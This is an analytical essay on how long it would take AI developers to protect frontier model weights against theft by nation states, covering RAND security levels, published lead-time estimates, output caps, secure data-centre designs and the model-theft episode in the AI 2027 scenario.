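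Brundage's plan relies on the file being large and on almost nobody needing direct access to it, because users and most researchers need only the model's answers. A developer could therefore put hardware on the data centre's cables that lets only certain kinds of data through and limits how much can pass each day. By Dean's figures, a thief taking 10 terabytes in two months would have to move about two megabytes every second. Limiting the flow to a tenth of that rate would stretch the copying to 20 months, by which time the model might be out of date. The limit would not stop somebody from carrying out a drive, so Brundage also wants guards and close supervision of anyone near the chips.

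His cost target would be hard to meet. RAND puts the budget of an OC5 operation at up to $1 billion, and Brundage expects training runs to cost more than that soon. For a model that cost $5 billion to train, the defender would have to make theft cost more than any operation on RAND's scale. RAND also warns that a state that already has the tools and access spends far less on one more operation than the full cost of developing them. And a state that can't get enough chips can't recreate the model at any price, so it may still prefer to steal it. Falling short of the target would still help, since a slower and more expensive theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. But the commenter's warning still applies if a developer describes this partial protection as SL5.

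### A dispute about the goal

Much of the argument about starting now may be about which of these goals to pursue. Someone who thinks no defence can stop a top-priority operation will see little point in a crash programme to reach SL5, but could still support limiting outgoing data this year. Someone who calls for SL5 immediately might accept a system that would probably hold for a few months, or might want one that holds for years. Even if these people agreed about every fact, they would estimate different lead times because they have different projects in mind.

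RAND's 2026 framework for algorithmic insights leaves each organisation to choose which insights to protect and against which attackers. For weights, a developer also has to choose how long the protection must last and what chance of failure it will accept.

Those choices depend partly on how quickly models go out of date. A developer that expects a stolen model to lose most of its value within six months might accept Dean's figure of a 95% chance of holding for two months, which gives about an 86% chance of holding for six if the periods are independent. A developer that thinks a stolen model capable of AI research would remain dangerous for years needs a much stronger defence, and probably has to start building it sooner.

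## How long nation-state protection is said to take

Published estimates of the time to SL5 range from about 12 months to "many years". In August 2026, RAND said that one kind of SL5 facility can be built with existing technology. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different projects, and some are targets rather than predictions.

### Where the five years comes from

The best-known figure is five years, usually credited to RAND. It can be traced to Ladish's February 2024 talk, in which he said RAND's work suggested that "some of the R&D" might take as long as five years. He added that he didn't know enough to judge whether this was true, and would love somebody to show him that it wasn't. When he recapped his argument soon afterwards, he said it could take five years to get to SL5, applying the upper limit for part of the research to the whole job.

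Only RAND's interim report was public at that point, so Ladish presumably got the number from it or from his conversations with the authors. The full report came out a few months later, but neither its conclusion nor the six chapters before it give a number of years for SL5. In the conclusion, RAND lists some of what SL5 requires, including strict limits on access to the weights and a new approach to building data centres, and says that some of these efforts "may require years to implement".

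Nevo, the report's lead author, discussed it in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an August podcast interview. The interviewer described the report's seven top-priority recommendations as feasible within about a year. But these are early steps, such as letting fewer employees read the weights, and a company could take all seven and still be far from SL5. Nevo said there was "huge uncertainty" about what the most capable attackers can do, which makes it hard to say how long an adequate defence would take to build.

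Other writers have stated RAND's claim more strongly than RAND did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, cites RAND for the claim that protection against the most capable states "could take many years". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to RAND's wording. It says that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but that critical ones, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would likely take years.

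The five-year figure is best read as a second-hand estimate, from around the start of 2024, of how long part of the development work might take. It excludes construction, which Harris and Harris estimate takes well over a year for a data centre. The total would therefore be more than six years if builders had to wait for the research to finish, but it might be closer to five if they could build while the research continued. It could be much less if the research went faster than expected.

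Two other figures are easy to mistake for estimates of lead time. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo's "within two years" refers to when AI models will matter for national security, which is a claim about the need date. In *Compute in America*, Datta describes a plan to build secure five-gigawatt computing clusters in the United States within three to five years. That figure is a construction goal, and "secure" there doesn't necessarily mean SL5.

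### Plans for 2028 and 2029

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, has published the most specific dates. It began work in March 2025 and brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators.

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said the task force wanted American labs to have the option of deploying SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. She thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years, since human-level AI might be less than two years away. She also thought the effort was "probably about three years late".

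Thiergart's one-to-two-year figure is her estimate of when protection would be needed, not of how long the work would normally take. Her remark that the work should have started three years earlier suggests that it would take roughly four to five years at a comfortable pace. This is close to the figure credited to RAND, but it isn't strong confirmation, because she was making an offhand judgement and knew RAND's report well.

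By March 2026 the task force was aiming for 2028 or 2029, 22 to 45 months away. The original three-year goal would have ended in spring 2028, so the new target allows a delay of up to about a year and a half. Thiergart and colleagues write that keeping SL5 possible by then "requires starting now", because developers can't add the slowest parts at short notice.

The task force also wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Those six months would start only after years of preparation. A lab that was ready at the end of 2029 and then decided to activate SL5 might not have the protection until the middle of 2030.

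Nevo wrote in 2025 that if American national security depended on this protection tomorrow, the country would "still be years away". In the version of his essay on the website of its publisher, the think tank Institute for Progress, he proposed that the White House coordinate a national effort over the next two to three years. The government would begin with a feasibility study, then build small pilot facilities for inference (running a finished model to answer queries). If these worked, it would build full-scale SL5 sites with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo doesn't say whether the full-scale sites would be finished within the two to three years.

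### The 12-month estimate

Dean's supplement to the AI 2027 scenario gives the shortest estimate, about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5. He assumes that the government makes the work a top priority, partly because China has already stolen a leading model, and that AI systems have become superhuman at cybersecurity. He also assumes larger weights files, which are harder to steal.

Dean supports the estimate with anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. He reports "some consensus" that implementing SL5 would probably take top-priority government assistance and more than six months. This supports his view that the job is hard and needs the government, but it is compatible with three or five years as well as with 12 months. The 12-month figure is his own modelling choice.

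Dean's estimate is also shorter than the minimum of 1.5 to 2 years that the expert consulted by Harris and Harris gave for SL4 alone. Dean's estimate covers a larger job, so the shorter time has to come from Dean's assumptions about government effort and superhuman AI.

AI might shorten the work by searching enormous amounts of code for flaws, rewriting insecure software and watching for suspicious behaviour by staff. It is less obvious that AI could speed up constructing a shielded building or delivering special equipment. Attackers would have AI too. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview published in July, Nevo says there are good reasons to expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, and that defenders will need time to catch up. The requirements for SL5 could therefore change during the 12 months.

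In Dean's forecast, lead time also depends on how a country organises its AI industry. He expects China to reach the top security level for model weights a few months before the United States, because China will have concentrated its AI work in one development zone while American data centres remain spread out. With more sites, there are more buildings and connections to protect.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

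RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, sets out a design for a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models. RAND says the facility can be built now. Nevo had said in July that RAND had already given the US government and frontier labs recommendations for data centres that could withstand the most capable states.

The design relies on three main techniques. The first is partitioning the facility's systems into separate zones, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically get access to the rest.

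The second is the data diode, a device that lets data travel only one way. An ordinary network connection carries traffic both ways, so a link that brings in users' questions could also carry weights out. A diode blocks the return path in hardware, so an attacker can't remove the block by taking over the software. But a facility that answers questions has to send something out, so diodes alone can't stop weights from leaving.

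RAND therefore also calls for formally verified protocols between zones, meaning that the rules for exchanging messages are mathematically proven to meet their specification. This can rule out whole classes of error that testing might miss. It doesn't help if the specification leaves something out, and it doesn't prevent other kinds of attack, such as bribing a guard.

RAND applies the same approach from the overall concept down to the circuits. The designers include only the features the facility needs, so there is less to check and less to attack. They use formal methods for the components that must be most trustworthy.

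A slide presentation from March 2026 gives more detail about how designers might reach such a design. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, began with the losses they wanted to prevent instead of a list of possible attacks. They mapped what a data centre does, removed every step and feature that seemed unnecessary, and then worked out what constraints the remaining parts had to obey. They chose a facility that:

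- can tolerate delays and operate intermittently
- uses fixed software and has no networking
- is custom-built for a special purpose
- restricts the physical goods that enter
- has very few people on site.

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside". If they are right, a developer can't reach SL5 by gradually improving its existing data centres, so the lead time must include designing and building a new one.

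RAND says its inference facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies", a large change from its position in 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart still listed whether inference could continue at all under SL5 as an open question. RAND seems to think it can, if users accept a much more limited service. The five-year estimate that Ladish reported was probably too long for inference, at least for the basic design.

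Even if builders could start today, a facility would take time to finish. RAND recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping. After that, somebody still has to build the facility, staff it and have skilled attackers test it.

RAND also acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government analyst could probably wait for an answer, but a company couldn't easily run a popular chatbot on such a system.

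The restriction to inference matters most for the debate about starting now, because a model has to be trained before it can move into the facility, and a thief could copy it during training. Nevo suggested in 2025 that small secure sites could hold models in an emergency if they were found to be dangerous after training, but this would help only if nobody had already stolen the weights.

Advocates of immediate hardening worry most about an AI that can do AI research. Fixed software is poorly suited to that work because developers would want to modify the model often and have it run experiments. They could perhaps keep the weights inside the facility and run the experiments elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues propose something similar, with the weights in tightly restricted enclaves and the experiments in a larger isolated network around them. But that network also needs protection, which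 makes the project much bigger than RAND's inference facility.

### Why the figures differ

The table puts the main figures together. A dash means that the source gives no clear starting level.

| Source | Date | Figure | Starting point | What it covers or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, reporting RAND's work | February 2024 | Up to 5 years | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | Some of the research and development |
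| RAND | 2024 | "Years" for some efforts | SL5 not yet possible | Probably needs help from the national security community |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | "Many years" | Security like an ordinary start-up's | New hardware and a new cluster design |
| Dean | April 2025 | About 12 months | SL3 | Top-priority government effort and superhuman AI |
| Workshop poll reported by Dean | April 2025 | More than 6 months | – | Top-priority government assistance |
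| Thiergart | May 2025 | Within 3 years | Most labs finishing SL2 | A target for having the option of SL5 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | June 2025 | "Many years" | – | Cites RAND |
| Nevo | 2025 | 2 to 3 years | No adequate facility exists | A coordinated national effort to create the option |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | "Years" | – | Hardware supply chains and facilities |
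| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | By 2028 or 2029 | – | A target for having the option, then up to 6 months to activate it |
| RAND | August 2026 | Can be implemented today | Proven technologies | Inference only, with fixed software and restricted access |

Several of these estimates seem to contradict each other only because they describe different projects. RAND's claim that builders could start on an inference facility today is compatible with the task force's claim that a network for training and research won't be ready before 2028. Neither claim covers how long it would take to protect a commercial service with millions of users at the same level.

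The role of government also changes what the estimates measure. Dean starts his 12 months when the government is already treating the problem as a top priority, so he leaves out the time needed to reach political agreement. Nevo's plan involves the White House, the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and several other departments. Thiergart thinks companies need to coordinate with one another and with the government for SL5, but not for lower levels. A company that starts alone might therefore finish some parts early and then wait years for the rest.

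The plans also differ in how much of the supply chain they would replace. Harris and Harris call the years needed to move production to the United States "time we may not have". Thiergart agrees that there isn't time, but she concludes that engineers should design other protections to compensate for parts and staff the project can't replace. She also considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry and wants a new vetting system. Her timetable is shorter partly because she leaves out some of the slowest work, so it depends on whether the substitutes are good enough to stop a top-priority state operation.

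### How strong the evidence is

None of these figures is based on a completed project. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an operation, and a year later RAND was still recommending prototypes. Governments have useful experience building highly secure facilities, but those facilities didn't have to support frontier AI development by competing commercial companies.

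The estimates in the table are also not fully independent. Nevo led the 2024 RAND report, wrote the 2025 proposal and directs the RAND centre that produced the inference design. Ladish had discussed the RAND work with Nevo and Lahav before giving his talk. Dean and the task force both build on RAND's levels. These people have more relevant expertise than most, so their agreement is some evidence, but it is closer to one informed view than to ten separate ones. Many of them also want developers to start now, and a long lead time strengthens the case for doing so.

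The task force's target deserves some weight because specialists from the labs and data centre companies helped develop it. But the project could still miss it, because large construction projects often finish late and this one depends on decisions by companies and governments that the task force doesn't control.

The evidence fairly clearly suggests that a developer starting from roughly SL3 would need years rather than months to reach SL5 at a site where it can train and study frontier models, but it doesn't support five years or any other exact number. Two to five years seems a reasonable range for planning, though the shorter end would require early government help and few surprises. A small inference facility might be ready sooner. Dean's 12 months might be achievable under his assumptions, but a developer that counted on it would be relying on AI help that may arrive only when the need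 is already urgent.

Uncertainty about how long the security work takes matters nearly as much as the disagreement about AI timelines. In the earlier invented example of the timing rule, cutting the lead time from four years to two lowers the faster forecaster's risk of finishing late almost as much as switching to the slower forecast would. Unlike the argument about AI progress, this uncertainty could be partly resolved by building something, because a prototype of RAND's facility would provide the first direct evidence of how long at least part of the work takes.

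## Which measures are quick and which take years

The measures behind a two-to-five-year total for SL5 take very different amounts of time. A company can delete spare copies of a model's weights within weeks, but it can't add a security feature to an AI chip that is already in production. RAND sorted its measures by the attackers they should stop, without giving a duration for each, and Thiergart and colleagues don't give durations in months either. The times in this table are therefore rough judgements, based on what people would have to write, buy, build or negotiate.

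| Rough lead time | Measures | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks to months | Fewer people with access to the weights, fewer copies, a first cap on outgoing data | Management decisions, and finding every copy and connection |
| A year or more | Insider threat programme, hardened interfaces to the weights, confidential computing on existing chips | Writing and testing software, hiring specialists |
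| Several years | Shielded buildings, chips with new security features, trusted suppliers, deeper staff vetting, an isolated network for training and research | Construction, chip design, contracts and possibly new laws |

### Fewer people and fewer copies

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights, through an interface that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

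A company could write these rules in a day and enforce them within months. They would still be disruptive, because most of the roughly 1,000 employees in Dean's estimate would lose some access.

The quick measures also depend partly on slower ones. Many popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) read the full weights. If a company withdraws access to the weights before it has built a safer interface, researchers who rely on those tools have to stop work.

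During a long training run, developers regularly save the model's state so that they can resume after a failure. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of widely used security standards, points out that each of these checkpoints is also a portable copy of the model. Developers can't do without checkpoints, but they can restrict access to the storage that holds them, and FAI recommends doing so now.

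### The arithmetic of a data cap

A thief needs to send out about 1.9 megabytes per second to copy Dean's 10-terabyte model in 60 days. If the developer caps outgoing data at 1% of that rate, or about 19 kilobytes per second, the copy takes 6,000 days, about 16 years.

RAND recommends caps of a similar size. The table shows them applied to the same 10-terabyte model. The last column is for a thief who needs only a tenth of the data.

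| Cap | Rate | Time to copy 10 terabytes | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None below the thief's target rate | 1.9 megabytes per second | 60 days | 6 days |
| 1% of the thief's target rate | 19 kilobytes per second | 16 years | 20 months |
| RAND's SL3 example for some interfaces: 1% of the weights per year | 3 kilobytes per second | 100 years | 10 years |
| RAND's SL4 example for all continuous connections: 5% of the weights per year | 16 kilobytes per second | 20 years | 2 years |
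| RAND's SL5 limit for an isolated network: 50 gigabytes per month | 19 kilobytes per second | 17 years | 20 months |

The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, which would cut a file stored at 16 bits per weight to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which run at a time, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink 10 terabytes to 625 gigabytes, which would take about a year to copy at 19 kilobytes per second. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual one.

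A cap on output can easily become too loose. RAND suggests, for example, that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte of output per month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave each year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 60 times RAND's example of a total limit, 1% per year. An attacker who controlled every account could take a tenth of the model in two months. Controlling all 50 would be difficult, but a developer should limit the accounts' combined output as well as each account's.

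### Why experts disagree about caps

RAND's experts disagreed about caps: some considered them cheap and useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND doesn't explain why, but some of the disagreement may come from experts having different uses of the model in mind.

A rate of 19 kilobytes per second allows roughly 3,000 words of plain text every second, which is plenty for a hundred researchers reading a model's answers. A service sending 50 tokens per second to each of a million customers at once would send out more than 200 megabytes per second, or 10 terabytes in about 12 hours. A simple cap on volume could not stop a theft from that service without also stopping the service, so the developer would also have to check what kind of data was leaving.

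AI research inside a company lies between these cases. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping its outgoing data small by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, or sending only high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. They acknowledge that limiting outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. If future models are small, developers will need other controls.

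The sceptics also make a good argument that a cap protects only the exits it covers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts, describes thieves moving weights through the main network, the separate networks administrators use to manage servers, or covert channels.

Unlike most defences, a cap on outbound bandwidth slows a thief even if nobody notices the break-in. That seems a strong reason to introduce one early for research systems. Anthropic already has a cap, which suggests that a company can adopt some version of one and keep working. At SL4, RAND suggests enforcing the limit in hardware, using cables with limited bandwidth. Installing such a cable is quick, but finding and closing every other route by which data could leave may take much longer.

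### Work that takes a year or more

A hardened interface lets researchers use a model without reading its weights. For example, researchers who want to train a model further need to send information through it in both directions. RAND suggests giving them two functions, neither of which returns the weights. The first accepts inputs and returns the results from the model's final layer, and the second accepts corrections for that layer and returns the corresponding corrections for the inputs.

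Such functions are hard to make safe. If a function returns one weight at a time, a program can call it repeatedly until it has every weight. RAND also warns that an engineer could extract the weights if the interface let them choose any formula for scoring the model's output. The security team therefore has to review each function, and researchers have to rewrite the tools that need full access. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review at SL4 because they depend on so much other software. A developer would have to either put a lot of effort into securing them or build its own.

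An insider threat programme also has quick and slow parts. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, and training staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. Checks can begin quickly, but it takes longer to develop staff who are willing to report a colleague and investigators who can judge the reports fairly.

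The security team has to grow too. RAND recommends at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount at SL3, whichever is larger, and about 100 people at SL4. At least ten of the SL4 team should have direct experience with capable states' hacking groups. Few people have this experience, so hiring them might take longer than writing the software.

Confidential computing may belong in two rows of the table. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it in 2024, and RAND considered it feasible in the near term, though not yet ready for production. Commercial AI chips now offer versions of it, but Thiergart and colleagues find that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor for part of the protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. A developer could probably use the existing versions within a year or so, but protection that works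 even when a state's agents can open the machine will need new chips.

### Two, four and eight layers

RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers rises because state attackers are likely to have several zero-days and methods the defender has never seen.

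Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared weakness that defeats every layer at once, such as a corrupt administrator who controls them all, the attacker's chances rise to about 29%, 11% and 5%. Adding more layers can't bring the risk below 5% while the shared weakness remains.

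Two pieces of security software on the same chip are not independent if a flaw in the chip can defeat both. A company can probably get two independent layers from tools it can already buy. Eight would require different hardware, different suppliers, physical barriers and several groups of trusted people, and these include most of the measures that are slow to put in place.

### What the SL5 Standard asks developers to start early

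Thiergart and colleagues limit the first version of their standard to measures that developers would struggle to add at short notice. It contains 43 controls in 10 families, including 11 on systems and communications and 9 on suppliers. They wrote it as a supplement to a large catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards agency, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

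Some of these controls would not take years by themselves. A company could draft stricter confidentiality agreements or list its suppliers fairly quickly. The number 43 is therefore a poor guide to how many separate projects a developer must start now. Chips, buildings and staff vetting are much clearer examples of slow work.

One control is for developers to require security features in their contracts for AI chips, including memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted connections between chips, and a way to verify which software each chip started with. Chip designers must include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. A developer that asks after the chips go on sale has to wait for a later generation. Even an early request may fail, because there are so few AI hardware vendors that buyers have little leverage, according to FAI.

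Developers may be able to avoid part of this wait. An AI chip works by running many small programs called kernels. A compromised host computer could run several approved kernels in an order that leaks the weights, even if each is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining kernels into larger, fixed programs and allowing only combinations that someone has checked for leaks. This wouldn't require the chip vendor's help, but it might complicate the developer's own software, and it wouldn't protect the chip against physical tampering.

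The building requirements come from US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier with no windows, except where safety codes require them. Builders must protect the openings for air and power and block radio signals. They must also condition the electricity supply so that changes in power use don't reveal secrets. The racks for the most sensitive systems need their own shielding, which reduces radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

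IAPS says that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. It also reports that American data centre companies raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024, and planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. With so much construction under way, developers have good reason to decide early how their buildings will be secured.

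But they could also build the wrong thing. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether the weights need a separate rack, room or building. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from July (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative, so it gives the least help with some of the parts that are hardest to change later.

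The standard sets five levels of sensitivity for staff. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and investigators interview people at the top two levels and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The company screens them again every 13 months.

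A developer can introduce many of these measures itself. Getting help from the government is the slow part, and might require classified contracts or a new law. Thiergart and colleagues don't know how much employee monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of states such as California and Illinois.

### Training across several sites

Some of the slow work starts with research. Developers may want to train one model across several data centres because a single site may not have enough power or chips. The sites then have to exchange updates to keep training the same model, and one update can be about as large as the model's weights.

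Under the SL5 Standard, each enclave (the isolated network where systems use the weights directly) must stay within a single facility, and enclaves may not have direct network connections to one another. Anything too large for the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives. At 19 kilobytes per second, a 10-terabyte update would take 16 years by network, while a courier could perhaps deliver it within a day.

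Couriers might still be far too slow, because sites in ordinary training may exchange updates every few seconds or minutes. Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Each site would work separately for a day, then exchange updates with the others on physical media, so a 90-day run would have only about 90 exchanges. They don't claim that this would produce an equally good model.

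Better network security might remove the problem. The standard already allows encrypted links between sites for less sensitive traffic, with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. If experts became confident that such links could withstand attacks by a state, the rule for weights might change. Until then, a developer doesn't know whether to plan one large secure site or several smaller ones. Research on this question could save years if it prevents a company from building the wrong network.

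### The slowest item sets the date

The durations in the following schedule are invented. Suppose a developer wants SL5 in 48 months. It can work on most items in parallel, but it must finish all of them by month 42 to leave six months for installation and testing.

| Item | Duration | Ready if begun now | Latest possible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with new security features | 36 months | Month 36 | Month 6 |
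| Shielded building | 30 months | Month 30 | Month 12 |
| Staff vetting system | 24 months | Month 24 | Month 18 |
| Hardened interfaces and insider threat programme | 12 months | Month 12 | Month 30 |
| Fewer copies, less access and a data cap | 3 months | Month 3 | Month 39 |
| Installation and testing | 6 months | Month 42 | Month 42 |

If everything starts now, the chips arrive in month 36 and the project finishes in month 42. Completing the building a year earlier wouldn't change the finish date, because the developer would still be waiting for the chips. If the chips were a month late, the project would finish a month late. If the developer could do without the new chips, perhaps by using checked combinations of kernels, the building would become the slowest item and the project would finish in month 36.

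The latest start for an item is the time to the deadline minus the time needed for the item and any work that has to follow it. For the chips, that is 48 − 36 − 6 = 6 months from now. Six months is very little spare time for a three-year project of uncertain duration, so a careful developer would begin at once, and would probably begin designing the building soon too. The vetting system has 18 months to spare in this example, but could have much less if it needs a new law.

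On this schedule, only two or three items need to start now, a much smaller commitment than a crash programme covering every SL5 measure. This fits RAND's advice to begin slow measures in parallel. But those items are also expensive, and the developer can't finish some of them without help from chip companies or the government.

The deadline is a poor guide to when to take the quick measures. A developer could leave the data cap until month 39 and still finish on time, but its current models would be easier to steal for more than three years.

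## The theft of a model in the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The forecast is written as a story and contains the most detailed public account of how a state might steal a frontier model and what would happen next. The five writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story centers on two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

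AI 2027 is so specific that it is bound to be wrong in places. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be useful even if it is unlikely.

### OpenBrain's security before the theft

In early 2026, OpenBrain is at SL2, which AI 2027 considers typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff. Around 5% of them work on security, but the company mostly blocks security policies that would slow its research. Its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a thief could speed up its own progress by nearly as much. By mid-2026, OpenBrain has reached SL3.

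China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is six months behind. Its government starts merging the country's AI companies and building a secure development zone at a nuclear power plant. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, which risks letting OpenBrain improve its defences first.

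The thieves wait, so SL3 has protected Agent-1, but it has also given them a reason to save their one attempt for a more dangerous model.

The stolen model is Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027. OpenBrain keeps it for internal use and shows it to the government in February. The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but China steals the weights before those requirements can help.

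### Two hours in February 2027

The thieves start with an insider's administrator credentials, which the insider may have given up willingly, under pressure or by accident. They use the credentials to get into about 25 servers that run copies of Agent-2. The servers use confidential computing, so the thieves extract the encryption keys through a side channel in the processor. During a routine update, the thieves then send out about 4% of the roughly three-terabyte file of model weights from each server.

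Each server sends its share at just under one gigabyte per second, so a 100-gigabyte piece takes a couple of minutes. All 25 servers together would use at most a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours, although Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places.

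An AI that monitors OpenBrain's traffic detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has already cut its development zone off from outside networks.

OpenBrain closes most of its external connections. It keeps the fast links between the data centres that are training models, but adds more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. By May it has a new model, Agent-3, whose file is about 10 terabytes. Copying it over the other remaining connections would take more than three months. AI 2027 counts this as SL4 for weights. It says this level of security offers no guarantee against an OC5 operation, but that American intelligence would expect to detect one in advance.

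Algorithmic secrets take longer to protect. The government requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, but one spy keeps sending secrets to Beijing until August, when wiretaps on employees expose the spy. By then DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

### Where the security forecast comes from

Dean explains the numbers behind this plot in his supplement. He expects incentives to harden to stay weak through 2025, because openly published Chinese models are close to the American frontier and companies gain more from giving their researchers easy access to the weights. In 2026 the American lead becomes worth protecting, because models that speed up research allow a lead to grow. China hardens because it fears that the United States will sabotage its project.

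His estimates for the leading company in each country are below. The levels for weights and secrets are separate scales modelled on RAND's.

| Date | Size of weights | OpenBrain, weights | DeepCent, weights | OpenBrain, secrets | OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | Compromised staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 TB | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
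| December 2026 | 8 TB | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 3 | 4 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

Dean uses separate scales for secrets and weights because secrets are much easier to steal. A thief needs about a kilobyte of text a month to steal secrets, which an employee can memorise, whereas the weights take up terabytes. Dean calls this a millionfold difference in bandwidth, but his figures of one kilobyte and two terabytes give a factor of two billion. He thinks that, at the time of writing, a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get important insights.

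The starting rate of compromised staff, 0.5%, is roughly the share of spies that Dean gives for the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. That share comes from one military project with wartime vetting, and it can include only spies who were eventually identified. The rise to 1% in 2026 is Dean's judgement about how much harder China will try.

A smaller team alone does not explain the fall to zero spies. If each of 100 people independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that none was compromised would be 37%, or 61% if each person's chance were 0.5%. Dean relies on surveillance and on access cuts that happen to remove the last spy.

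He also polled security professionals at two events. At a November 2024 workshop, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. The other group had about ten members. On average they gave:

- a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month about a state's theft of weights in 2027
- a 33% chance that, on learning that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months
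- a 42% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's huge data centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 standards before 2028.

Dean adjusts the first and third figures upwards because the scenario assumes fast AI progress and an attentive government. The polls are a useful record of what some informed people expected, but people who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most, and ten answers are too few for a precise percentage.

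The supplement's dates are less certain than the table suggests. Dean's table puts the top security level for secrets in December 2027, but his text puts it in 2028, after another three to six months of work. A bigger inconsistency is between the supplement and the story. Dean says the main challenge in reaching level 3 for weights is restricting fast connections out of data centres. OpenBrain has supposedly reached that level by February 2027, yet the thieves use such connections, and the company closes them only after the theft.

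The supplement is a reasoned forecast that combines extrapolated trends, one historical analogy, small polls and a good deal of judgement. The theft in the scenario illustrates how an attack could work, but it is not independent evidence that one will happen.

### Why China steals only one model

A reader on the forum LessWrong called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice. The reader argued that the scenario gives China enormous resources and long-standing spies, and that Agent-3 and Agent-4 are worth much more than Agent-2. The reader added that China could also copy the models' abilities through distillation, without stealing the weights.

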